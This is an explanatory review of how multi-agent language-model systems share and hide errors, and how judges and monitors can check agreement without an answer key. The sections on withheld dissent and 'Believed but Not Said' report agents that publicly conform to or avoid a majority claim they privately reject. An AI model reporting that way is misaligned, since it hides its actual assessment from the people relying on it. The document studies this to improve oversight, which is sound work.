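The simulation can't show why the copies give the same wrong answer to a question. Difficulty may be part of the reason. Knight and Leveson favored that explanation for their students, who named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest in a questionnaire. Kohli measured an item's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it, and found that this explained only 7% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, or 13.5% with a finer division of the items. This measure probably understates the role of difficulty, because a question that people find easy can still be hard for models. But the result does suggest that models share weaknesses that people don't have.

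Shared training data is the usual explanation for those weaknesses. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so a popular misconception in that text can reach all of them. This would fit the finding that GPT and Claude models choose the same wrong options more often than we would expect from their separate habits. But none of these studies varied the training data while keeping everything else the same, so the explanation remains an inference. Models may also be related in ways that buyers can't see. Kim and colleagues found two models on Helm, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no published connection between the two models.

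Agents can also pick up the same false claim while they work, for example from misleading web pages, which may explain the extra shared errors on GAIA. Using a different model won't help much, since any model that relies on such a page will record the same claim. Requiring one agent to use a different source might help.

How a developer poses the question is another common cause, and the easiest to change. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. Ali detected no such groups when one model's answers were drawn independently, but they appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed (the number that fixes the model's chance choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. Parallel agents usually get identical instructions, so a misleading example would affect all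 of them.

The order of answer options has a similar effect. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* describes a test that randomly shuffled the options in 48 GPQA questions. A smaller version of GPT-4.1 chose "D" only about 16% of the time, whatever option was there, and the content of its majority answer stayed the same across orders on just 35% of the questions. Some of its apparent confidence was therefore a preference for certain positions. Copies that see the options in the same order will share that preference, but showing them different orders exposes it by making them disagree.

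However, rewording the instructions doesn't always stop agents from making the same mistake. The 53 students in the main experiment wrote their own prompts, but on 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried the question. More varied prompts might have led to different answers on some of these questions, since only two or three students tried each one on average, and they may have shared ideas in class.

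## Why the other agents may say nothing

A mistake can also stay hidden when no other agent makes it. Suppose one agent reports that a company's revenue was $40 million, when it was $45 million. If no other agent looked up the revenue, nobody will contradict the $40 million. Another agent may have found the correct figure but left it out of its report, or disagreed privately while agreeing with the group in public. Both figures may also reach a reader who never compares them.

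In *ExComm*'s runs, all four agents worked on the same problem, and roughly a fifth of errors went unmentioned. The share is probably higher when each agent has a different part of the work, because often only one agent looks at a given point.

### Conflicts planted in legal documents

*Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, the study with 73 planted conflicts, follows pairs of conflicting figures through such a system to see where they get lost. In its 11 tasks, from a set of legal tasks called Harvey LAB, agents review a company's documents and write a report on the warning signs. The researchers planted the conflicts by picking figures that appeared in several places and changing them in some of those places. A report passed only if another model judged that it flagged the discrepancy and accurately described the difference between the figures.

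The agents worked under three rules:

- **No delegation.** One agent reads the documents and writes the report.
- **Optional delegation.** A lead agent may read documents itself, create workers, and give them overlapping assignments.
- **Compulsory delegation.** Workers read separate parts of the collection. The lead cannot open the documents and relies on what the workers report.

GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each did every task twice under each rule, with about the same budget. For each rule, that gave 438 chances to detect a conflict.

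| | No delegation | Optional | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents retrieved both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Both figures reached the lead | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| The report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

When delegation was compulsory, the agents retrieved both figures much more often than a single agent did, but their reports flagged slightly fewer conflicts. The drop from 16.2% to 13.2% is only 13 conflicts out of 438 and could be chance, but the extra retrieval had no visible benefit.

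### Where the second figure disappears

The study's counts show what happened to the 438 pairs under compulsory delegation.

| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The workers did not retrieve both figures | 31% |
| The workers retrieved both but left at least one out of their reports | 45% |
| Both figures reached the lead, but the report did not flag the conflict | 11% |
| The report flagged the conflict | 13% |

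The largest loss came when workers reported their findings to the lead. They reported both figures for only 35.2% of the pairs they had retrieved. If a worker sees only one revenue figure, nothing sets it apart from the hundreds of other numbers in its documents. At least one figure went missing in 73.2% of cases when different workers had read the two figures, compared with 50.5% when a single worker had read both.

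Comparing two claims requires having both, so a single omission prevents it. If each worker independently passes along a given figure 52% of the time, both figures arrive 27% of the time (0.52 × 0.52), which is about the rate for the split pairs. Even if workers passed along 80% of figures, only 64% of pairs would arrive complete.

The lead also missed many conflicts when it had both figures. It flagged 72.2% of the pairs that came from one worker, but only 17.1% (6 of 35) of those split between workers. The split pairs were not much harder to catch, since single agents working without delegation flagged 28.6% of them and 33.3% of the pairs from one worker. Part of the gap is probably because a worker that reports both figures may already have noticed that they disagree. The lead then only has to repeat the warning, whereas it has to find the conflict itself when the figures arrive in separate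 reports.

Delegation seemed to help as long as one worker read both figures. In those cases, agents required to delegate detected the conflict 34.2% of the time, compared with 22.5% for single agents on the same conflicts. When different workers read the two figures, agents required to delegate detected the conflict 10.0% of the time, compared with 18.9% for single agents.

An agent may not compare two conflicting figures even when it has read both. Single agents missed at least two thirds of the conflicts for which they had retrieved both figures. GPT-5.6 Luna retrieved 69.9% of the pairs and Claude Haiku 5.5 retrieved 21.2%, but each flagged 15.8%.

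Optional delegation had the highest detection rate with every model, but the improvement over a single agent ranged from 2 points for GPT-6 Luna to 14 for Haiku. The GPT models created workers in fewer than half of their runs. With each of these models, the workers reported both figures for only one pair in 146, so the improvement is very unlikely to have come from their reports. Haiku created workers in every run, so its result is better evidence for letting the lead check documents and assign overlapping reviews.

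The study cannot show which part of compulsory delegation did the harm, because the rule forced the lead to use workers, gave the workers separate documents, and kept the lead from reading the sources, all at once. The conflicts were all planted numbers, in just 11 tasks. The workers had not made mistakes, since each could correctly copy its figure from a document that contradicted another. Agents that misread a document might describe it differently, and a lead might find those conflicts easier or harder to notice.

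Even when an agent passes on a claim, it may change the claim or drop its source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three systems that search the web and write reports with citations. The researchers compared sampled sentences from each agent with the information that agent had received. Components that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in about 1% to 15% of sentences, while one that summarized all the results of a search together made them in 62%. Some of these mistakes were missing citations rather than unsupported statements, but a missing citation also makes a conflict between claims harder to settle. In one test, the researchers passed on excerpts from the sources instead of an agent's notes and told the lead agent to avoid uncited information. The share of claims supported by their citations rose by 5%.

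### Facts that only one member knows

People in groups also fail to mention what they know. In 1985, the social psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus described what researchers now call a hidden profile. All members of a group know some facts that favor the wrong choice. Each member also knows a few facts that nobody else has, and together these point to the right choice. The group usually talks about what everyone already knows. A 2012 meta-analysis, summarized by Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) in *Consilience*, found that groups discussed far more common than unique information and were less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members knew all the facts.

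This is partly because a fact that more members know has more chances to be mentioned. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. In a group of four, the probability that somebody mentions a fact everyone knows is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, but a fact that only one member knows still has a 30% chance. With seven members, the first probability rises to 92% and the second stays at 30%.

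Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned the idea into a test for language models called HiddenBench. In one task, four agents choose between three destinations: West City across a bridge, East Town through a tunnel, and North Hill by a driveway. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town offers shelter, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one of these facts:

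- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel, which leaves North Hill. No single fact contradicts the claim that West City is reachable. A program that compared claims only in pairs could therefore miss the problem even if every agent reported its fact.

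HiddenBench has 65 such tasks. The researchers wrote three, adapted five from studies of people, and kept 57 of the 200 that GPT-4.1 generated. They kept a generated task only if agents that knew all the facts were correct at least 80% of the time and agents that didn't were correct at most 20% of the time before talking. Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Groups of Gemini-2.5-Pro agents did best, at 67.1%.

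People did not do well either. On the three handwritten tasks, human groups improved from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, while people who had all the facts from the start scored 60.4%. GPT-4.1 improved from 0.8% to 23.3%, and scored 73.3% when given all the facts.

The agents could use the facts once they had them. When the researchers made every agent disclose everything in its first message, GPT-4.1 scored 92.6% and Gemini-2.5-Flash 98.2% on 18 tasks. Instructions alone helped much less. On the three handwritten tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 36.7% when told that the agents had different information, and 46.7% when told to share everything.

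Larger groups seemed to gain less from discussion, which improved GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. But groups of six gained more than groups of five, most group sizes were tested on only five to seven tasks, and the tasks differed between sizes. The arithmetic above makes the trend plausible, but these results are weak evidence for it.

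### Drawing out what each agent knows

Forcing agents to disclose everything works when each has one or two extra facts. An agent that has read thirty contracts cannot fit them all in a message, so it has to choose what to include.

Li and colleagues tried a procedure that leaves the choice to the agents. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarize the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and vote. Accuracy on the 18 tasks was 80.0% with GPT-4.1, 72.7% with Gemini-2.5-Flash and 74.3% with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

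The study lists baselines of only 4% to 17% for these tasks, which probably exaggerates the improvement. In another experiment, which appears to use three of the same 18 tasks, Flash-Lite scored 66.7% after ordinary discussion. Those three tasks alone would bring its average over all 18 to at least 11%, yet its listed baseline is 4.3%. The baselines may have been measured before the discussion. On the full set of 65 tasks, ordinary discussion brought Flash-Lite to 39.4% and Flash to 55.0%, so the procedure probably helps, but by less than the listed figures suggest.

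Babu and colleagues gave the job of drawing out facts to a separate controller. After every message in their system, Consilience, each agent states how likely it considers each answer. The controller uses these estimates and the transcript to measure how much the agents disagree, whether the last message added anything new, and whether the group is becoming confident without new evidence. It then takes one of four actions:

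1. Ask an agent to challenge the leading answer.
2. Ask an agent to explain its disagreement.
3. Ask an agent for a new fact.
4. Bring in an agent that has said little.

For the first two actions, it picks the agent whose estimates differ most from the group's. For the other two, it picks the one that has spoken least, since that agent is the most likely to have information the others lack.

With fixed rules for choosing the action, Consilience averaged 83% on HiddenBench across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents simply took turns and about 70% for single agents that had all the facts. Models can overlook evidence in a long list of facts, and receiving the evidence one piece at a time, with an explanation of what each piece rules out, may help.

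Consilience also has a statistical guarantee, but this seems to contribute little to accuracy. Before the controller acts, the system tries every available action in a separate copy of the discussion. If the proposed action is much worse than the best one, the system replaces it. The guarantee covers how often the controller's proposals are nearly as good as the best action, by the system's own measure of a good discussion. It does not cover whether the final answer is right. Without this check, the same 12 models averaged about 82%. Trying every action also multiplies the number of model calls.

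The instructions suit HiddenBench particularly well because they tell agents to state clearly whether a fact rules out an option, and many of the hidden facts do. On a second set of tasks, where agents planned group trips and had to weigh many preferences, they scored 65% with the same rules and 50% when taking turns.

### Disagreement that an agent keeps to itself

An agent may know that a claim is wrong and still not contradict it because most other agents accept it. Parallel agents can follow a majority in this way only once they start reading one another's answers.

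Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, measured this by asking each agent for a public answer and a private one. In their main task, five agents choose between two job candidates. The shared briefing lists three points for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Only some agents have enough private notes to see which candidate is stronger. In each of three rounds, every agent publishes a recommendation and may share one of its notes. Each round, the researchers also ask every agent separately for its own answer and tell it that nobody else will see the reply.

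An agent has an opportunity to dissent when its last private answer differs from the published majority. If it then publishes the majority's answer, the researchers count this as withholding. Agents withheld dissent more often when their instructions emphasized group cohesion and less often when they were asked for honest dissent.

A simple model shows when withholding should stop a group from recovering. Suppose only a small minority has the right answer. Let c be the probability that a member of the minority withholds it, and a the probability that an agent that withholds also adopts the majority's answer privately. The minority then loses supporters at a rate of c × a. Members who speak up win supporters at a net rate of γ, so the minority gains (1 − c) × γ. It grows only if the gain exceeds the loss, which means that c must be below

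c* = γ / (γ + a).

If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the limit is about 55%. At a withholding rate of 40%, the minority gains 0.36 and loses 0.20 per member in each round, so it grows. At 70%, it gains 0.18 and loses 0.35, so it shrinks.

Across nine models, the further a group's withholding rate rose above its own limit, the less discussion improved accuracy. The pattern also appeared on HiddenBench and on a set of medical diagnoses, but was unclear on questions that required combining several documents. Agents withheld more in the medical and hiring tasks, where a single private clue was weak evidence against the majority, than on HiddenBench, where each clue rules out an option.

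Mansuri and colleagues tested whether withholding caused the loss by replacing the agents' published answers in runs with four models. Always publishing the majority's answer nearly eliminated the benefit of discussion. Always publishing the agent's private answer improved only GPT-4o-mini. The other three models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answer in public and in private.

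Most of these models had little secret disagreement left to reveal. The study measures withholding against the agent's previous private answer, and by the time the agent published the majority's answer, its private answer had often changed too. That change may be conformity or a reasonable response to new evidence. Reasoning models had a different problem. They tended to share the notes that supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini, although weaker, revealed more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion.

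Public and private answers differ more when agents can avoid giving an answer. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, had ten agents chat about a factual question for 16 rounds. In the main condition, three had instructions to keep asserting a false answer. The researchers asked the other seven for their private answers after each round. Agents that privately had the right answer rejected the false one in only 61.9% of their messages, endorsed it in 2.3%, and hedged or ignored it in the rest.

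The same thing happened with false answers. The seven agents privately held the false answer in 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in only 19.7%. A program that compared only the messages would have missed most of these errors, because the agents never stated them. The real gap may be somewhat smaller, since a language model labeled the messages and, as Huang and colleagues note, implicit endorsements are easy to miss.

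The difference between the two studies is probably due largely to their format. The agents on the hiring panel had to publish a choice every round, whereas those in the chat could write whatever they liked. An agent that has to publish a choice cannot hedge as easily, though it can still publish the majority's choice.

An agent that gives in may still keep some trace of its original view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that when four models gave up their own answer to join a majority, their internal activity still represented the intermediate fact their first answer was based on. This suggests that the information was not lost, but it does not prove that the agents still believed their first answers, since a model can represent a fact without accepting it.

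A simpler way to preserve disagreement is to record every agent's answer before it sees the others'. *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 480 workplace decisions, such as whether to approve a case, block it or send it for review. Four agents first decided alone, then read comments that hinted at a group preference without stating one. Accuracy fell by 13 to 48 points with all nine models. The comments were scripted and favored a wrong answer, so these figures do not measure how often real agents mislead one another.

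When agents then saw one another's original decisions, they returned to the right answer in 62% to 100% of the cases where they had abandoned it. With eight of the nine models, accuracy ended within two points of where it had started. So the agents had gained nothing over their first, separate decisions, which a program could have compared without any discussion.

### Dividing the work or overlapping it

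Splitting up a task lets agents cover more material, but it leaves no second claim to compare with the first. Suppose a team has 120 documents and four agents that can each read 30. If they divide the documents evenly, they read everything once, and when an agent misreads a document, no other agent has read it and can contradict the mistake. If two agents read each document, the team can cover only 60 documents unless it doubles the amount it can read.

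The number of extra readings needed to expose a mistake depends on how often agents misread a document and how often a second reader repeats the mistake. If the first reader is wrong about 5% of documents, and the second makes the same mistake in 30% of those cases, each extra reading exposes a mistake with probability 0.05 × 0.7, or 3.5%. Exposing one mistake therefore takes about 29 extra readings on average.

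| First reader's error rate | Second reader repeats the mistake | Extra readings per exposed mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 29 |
| 5% | 80% | 100 |
| 20% | 30% | 7 |
| 20% | 80% | 25 |

Overlap in what agents read is therefore more useful for documents that they often misread, or for claims on which much of the later work depends. A different model also works better as the second reader, since a copy of the first is more likely to repeat its mistake.

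These estimates hold only if both claims reach someone who compares them. If both claims get through the handoff in only 27% of pairs, as with the split pairs in the planted-conflict study, the number of readings needed rises from 29 to more than 100. A developer might therefore gain more by improving the workers' reports than by increasing overlap.

A contradiction between two documents can go unnoticed even when every document is read twice, because the same agent may not have read both. To catch it, one agent has to read both documents, or the agents that read them have to report both claims. A developer can make sure that each pair of documents is read by at least one agent by dividing the collection into equal parts and giving each pair of parts to one agent. With three parts, one agent reads the first and second, another reads the first and third, and another reads the second and third.

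| Parts | Agents needed | Share of the collection each agent reads | Total reading, in copies of the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 67% | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 50% | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 20% | 9 |

With g parts, the agents together read the equivalent of g − 1 copies of the collection. That may be manageable for three or four parts, but the total rises quickly if each agent can read only a small share. An agent that reads both documents may also still miss the conflict, as the single agents in the planted-conflict study showed.

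It would take less work to keep the documents divided among the workers and change how they report. Each worker could enter every figure of certain kinds in a shared list, with its date, definition and source, and a program could compare the entries. Workers would no longer have to guess which figures matter, and the lead would not have to notice conflicts across separate summaries. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* proposes testing better ways of reporting but does not try any. Such a list could expose contradictions between documents, but if only one worker has read a document and misread it, the list will contain the wrong figure, with no second reading to check it against.

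## What can be tested without an answer key

Nearly all the figures so far come from tests with known answers. Someone who uses agents on a new problem has no answer key, only the agents' records and the pattern of agreement between them. That pattern can prove that some claims are false and set a minimum on the number of errors, but it cannot prove that any claim is true.

### Counting errors from disagreements

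Suppose two graders mark the same ten answers as right or wrong and disagree on three. One of them must be wrong in each disagreement, so together they have made at least three errors. At least one grader has therefore made two or more errors, so they cannot both have marked at least 90% of the answers correctly.

The graders share any errors on the other seven answers, so each answer they both grade wrongly adds two errors to the total. Between them, they may have made as few as 3 errors or as many as 17. If they had agreed on all ten answers, they would have the same score, but it could be anything from zero to ten.

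Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) turns this logic into an alarm in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and a program checks, for every possible answer key, whether all the graders could meet that minimum. If no key allows it, at least one grader falls short, whatever the right answers are. Corrada-Emmanuel calls the alarm "no-knowledge" because it needs no information about the subject of the test.

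The example in both papers uses 25 pairs of chatbot answers from the MT-Bench benchmark. Two graders judged whether the first answer in each pair was better, the second was better, or the two were tied. One grader was GPT-4, and the other was the group that created the benchmark, whose judgments were combined into one verdict per pair.

| Verdict | Creators | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer is better | 5 | 4 |
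| Second answer is better | 10 | 18 |
| Tie | 10 | 3 |

The program distinguishes answer keys only by how many verdicts of each kind they contain, which leaves 351 possibilities for 25 items. The requirement applies to each kind separately. If the key contained eight ties, for instance, GPT-4 could have identified at most three of them (38%) and would fail a 50% requirement.

Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm goes off for any requirement above 46%, but the published counts don't support this figure. If the key contained 6 firsts, 15 seconds and 4 ties, the creators could be right on 5 of the firsts, 10 of the seconds and all 4 ties. GPT-4 could be right on 4 of the firsts, all 15 seconds and 3 of the ties. Both graders would be right on at least two thirds of each kind, so a 50% requirement would not trigger the alarm. The item-by-item counts in the earlier paper fit this key too.

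The alarm goes off for any requirement above two thirds. For GPT-4 to meet such a requirement, the answer key could contain at most 5 "first" verdicts, because GPT-4 chose "first" only 4 times. By the same reasoning, the key could contain at most 14 "second" verdicts and 4 ties. These add up to only 23 of the test's 25 items, so no possible key would let GPT-4 meet the requirement.

The logic is sound, but the alarm is less sensitive than the papers suggest. According to a majority of human experts, GPT-4 was right on only about 14% of the ties, and the creators were right on 25% of the firsts. A user who required 50% accuracy could not have detected either failure from the counts alone.

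Knowing a little about the answer key can help. If the user knew that it contained seven ties, as the experts' verdicts did, they could conclude that GPT-4 was right on at most three of them, and a 50% accuracy requirement would trigger the alarm.

Comparing verdicts item by item can also reveal errors that don't show up in the totals. Two graders might each return ten "first" verdicts and ten "tie" verdicts on 20 items, yet disagree on every item. They would have made at least 20 errors between them, despite having identical totals.

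The alarm does not show which grader is at fault, because that can differ between possible answer keys. Corrada-Emmanuel compares it to a smoke alarm, which doesn't locate the fire. The method also assumes that every item has a right answer, which is doubtful for MT-Bench, where human experts agreed only about 80% of the time.

It also fails if every grader makes the same mistakes. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, recommend using enough graders that it is more likely for a few to fail than for all to fail. This is hard to do with language models, because similar models make few errors independently of one another.

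### Asking about a claim and its opposite

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that models share some errors, even when the models agree. They ask each model separately about two claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both has accepted a false claim. If two models each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim, and we can establish this without knowing which claim is false.

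| Model 1 accepts | Model 2 accepts | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims | Both claims | Both models accept the same false claim |
| Both claims | Only "smaller" | Model 1 accepts a false claim; model 2 may be right or wrong |
| Only "smaller" | Only "larger" | One model is right and the other is wrong |
| Only "smaller" | Only "smaller" | Both are right or both are wrong |

The consistency floor is the share of pairs on which both models accept both claims. The rate of false agreement, the share of pairs on which both models accept the false claim, is at least this high. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the floor is 6%, and the other 4 false agreements go undetected.

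They remain hidden because at least one of the models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, an error that Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. When both models flip a pair, their verdicts are perfectly consistent. Two models that accept "smaller" and reject "larger" are right about 61 and 72, but the same verdicts would be wrong if the numbers were swapped. We can tell these cases apart only because we know which number is larger.

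This also means that the verdicts give no useful maximum for the number of false agreements. Suppose the two models both accept the same claim in 90 of the 100 pairs. One false agreement is certain in each of the 6 pairs where they accept both claims. In each of the other 84, the claim they both accept could be true or false, so the total number of false agreements could be anywhere from 6 to 90. Gorbett and colleagues prove that these limits are the tightest possible without further assumptions.

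### How much the floor certifies

Gorbett and colleagues calculated the floor for up to 15 models on four sets of claims. They compared the models' yes/no answers with probes, the classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They then used the answer key to measure what share of the false agreements the floor had certified.

| Source of the verdicts | Simple facts | Questions about a passage | Whether one text implies another | Film reviews |
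|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 98% | 74% | 71% | 85% |
| Yes/no answers, bias removed | 78% | 33% | 30% | 45% |
| Probes trained on both claims | 77% | 5% | 21% | 34% |
| Probes trained on one claim | 81% | 20% | 46% | 32% |

Much of the strong result in the first row comes from the models' bias towards "yes", since a model that accepts nearly everything will often accept both claims in a pair. When the researchers made each model accept only as many claims as its probe did, the floor certified less than half of the false agreements on every set except the simple facts.

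Probes contradicted themselves less often, partly because the researchers had trained them on both claims of each pair. On the questions about a passage, both probes flipped the pair in 73% of false agreements, and the floor certified only 5%. Training on just one claim of each pair raised the 5% to 20%. The table covers one kind of probe. With a second kind, the floor certified 37% to 48% after training on both claims and 59% to 98% after training on one.

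A low floor is therefore a poor sign of reliability. A developer could train models to answer opposite claims consistently, and the floor would fall even if the models made as many shared errors as before.

Someone who relies on agreement needs to know what share of the agreed claims is false. With the bias removed, the median share was between 8% and 37% on the three harder sets, depending on the set and the threshold. The certified floor was between 2% and 11%. The test therefore provides evidence of shared error, but it can easily miss most of that error.

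The method also requires pairs in which exactly one claim is true. Gorbett and colleagues took theirs from the structure of existing tests, but a developer would have to write them by pairing each value in the agents' records with its denial. Two conflicting values from the records are usually unsuitable as a pair because both can be false, like the 72 and 48 in the earlier example.

### Errors common to a whole panel

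Many systems use judges that give scores instead of yes/no verdicts. Suppose three judges give one answer 8, 9 and 8 points, and another answer 6, 7 and 6. The first answer may be two points better, or the answers may be equally good and all three judges may have given the first one two extra points for its confident tone. Both cases produce the same scores, so comparing the judges can't show which one is true.

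*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that scores alone cannot reveal an error common to all the judges, no matter how many judges there are. Each score is the answer's true quality plus the judge's error. If we add some amount to the quality and subtract it from every judge's error, no score changes. Finding a shared error therefore requires an outside measure of quality (an "anchor") or a further assumption about how the errors arise.

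They also show why the spread of the scores can mislead. Suppose each judge's error has a shared part, with variance C, and an independent part, with variance U. For J judges whose scores are otherwise on the same scale,

variance of the average score's error = C + U/J

expected spread between judges = U × (J − 1)/J.

Judges who disagree more can have a more accurate average, because the error they share affects the average but not their spread. Suppose five judges have a shared error with variance C = 1 and individual errors with variance U = 0.5. Their spread is 0.4, and the variance of their average's error is 1.1. Five other judges with C = 0 and U = 2 have a spread of 1.6, but the variance of their average's error is only 0.4.

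Shared errors can do more damage when a system generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. The more answers it generates, the more likely it is that a large shared error inflates the score of at least one.

An anchor, such as a program that checks the final answer or a grade from a person, has errors too. If researchers subtract a noisy grade from every judge's score, the noise enters every estimated error and looks exactly like a mistake the judges share. Afrin and Shihab show that two anchors can solve this problem if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors.

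That condition is hard to check, and the method may need a lot of data. With 80 pairs of answers to school arithmetic problems, the guarantee was too loose to be informative. The researchers estimate that a useful guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs.

*A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) considers anchors that share the judges' bias. If the people who write the reference grades also prefer a confident tone, the calculation may count that preference as quality. Sunkavalli's method for estimating how far an anchor shares the judges' errors relies on a simple model of those errors. Both real panels in the study, one of people and one of language models from six providers, failed a preliminary test of that model.

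### Estimating error rates from agreement

The best-known attempt to avoid the need for an answer key is much older. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating doctors' error rates from their diagnoses alone. A typical version works as follows:

1. Take the majority's answer to each question as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates by comparing the judge's answers with the provisional ones.
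3. Recalculate the probable answers, giving more weight to judges who seem reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) explains that the method assumes judges err independently, given the true answer. Suppose three judges answer yes/no questions, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of questions and wrong on 0.8%, so a unanimous answer is right 98.5% of the time.

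Now suppose the three judges always make the same mistakes and are wrong on 20% of the questions. Because they never disagree, the method estimates that none of them ever makes a mistake. When most judges share an error and one doesn't, the method tends to treat the majority's answer as correct and lower its estimate of the dissenter's reliability.

In Kohli's panel of nine judges, the Dawid-Skene method was right on 70.7% of the statement pairs, slightly worse than a simple majority vote at 72.0%. On three other sets of questions, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy reached only 72.2% on the statement pairs, so better weighting does not seem to overcome the errors the judges share.

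Gorbett and colleagues used the method to estimate an upper limit on how often two models falsely agree, which is the lower of their two estimated error rates. On yes/no questions about film reviews, false agreement exceeded the estimated limit for 51 of 78 pairs of models. On simple facts, it exceeded the limit for only 9 of 105 pairs. Someone without an answer key would not know whether the estimated limit was reliable for their task.

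### Ranking the claims that models agree on

A developer who can't check every agreed claim could start with those most likely to be false. The strength of the agreement helps a little in finding them. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, the share of a model's 50 answers that matched was only weakly related to whether the most common answer was right, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The vote can't help a developer choose among unanimous verdicts, because they all show the same level of agreement.

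Gorbett and colleagues therefore looked for signs of error inside the models. They trained a classifier, called a false-agreement detector, on the activations of two models to predict which of the claims the models agreed on were false. They evaluated it by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen false claim a higher risk score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. For example, two false claims and three true ones form six pairs, so a detector that ranks the false claim higher in five of them has an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83.

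The researchers tested the detector on agreements between two kinds of probe. Mass-mean probes compare a claim with the average true claim and the average false one. Logistic probes, which are more accurate, learn the boundary between true and false claims directly.

| Ranking method | AUROC, mass-mean probes | AUROC, logistic probes |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on the same set of claims | 0.82 | 0.73 |
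| Detector trained on other sets | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Confidence of the less certain probe | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The detector worked reasonably well on the kind of claims it had learned from. Among the 10% of agreed claims it ranked riskiest, 31% to 48% were false, depending on the set, compared with 5% to 18% of all agreed claims. Its performance dropped sharply on new sets, where the mass-mean version ranked claims worse than chance about one time in six. A developer checking a new kind of claim would usually be using the detector on claims unlike those it had learned from.

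The detector did as well with activations from the better of the two models alone as with activations from both, so it seems to pick up signs of each model's own errors rather than anything specific to errors the models share.

Logistic probes trained only to separate true claims from false ones did better still, ranking the mass-mean probes' agreements with an AUROC of 0.90. This is less useful than it sounds, because a developer who has the more accurate probes would normally use them for the original verdicts too, and would then need to find the errors that those probes share. For those shared errors, the best score in the table is 0.77.

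That score comes from the simplest method, which ranks agreed claims by the confidence of the less certain probe. It needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. With mass-mean probes, 23% of the claims in the tenth it ranked riskiest were false, compared with 10% of all agreed claims, so checking that tenth first would find errors more than twice as fast as checking at random. But all these methods need access to a model's activations, which providers of closed models generally don't offer.

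### What a small graded sample adds

A person can measure shared error by checking a random sample of the claims that agents agree on. If 5 of 100 are false, the best estimate of the error rate among all agreed claims is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 11%. If none of the 100 is false, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1% requires about 300 claims with no errors. This method works however the agents' mistakes are related, but the person must be able to determine whether each sampled claim is true.

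Even a smaller sample can expose a false assumption of independence. About 9% of the unanimous verdicts in Kohli's panel were wrong, but almost none would have been if the panel members' errors had been independent. Someone who checked 50 of these verdicts at random would have had a better than 99% chance of finding at least one error. With independent errors, that chance would have been about half a percent.

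If graders' errors are independent, checking very few answers can be enough to find their error rates. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues note that the pattern of agreement between yes/no graders then leaves only two possible sets of error rates. In special cases, such as when a grader must be either always right or always wrong, checking one question shows which set is correct. Language models' errors are usually correlated, so developers can't rely on so few checks.

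Judges can still help to choose which items a person checks. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe one such method in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*. It sends an item to a person more often when the judges' scores predict the human label poorly. Every item has some chance of being selected, and the calculation corrects for the uneven chances. For example, an item with a 20% chance counts five times if a person checks it. The result remains valid even if all the judges make the same mistakes, because their scores affect only its precision.

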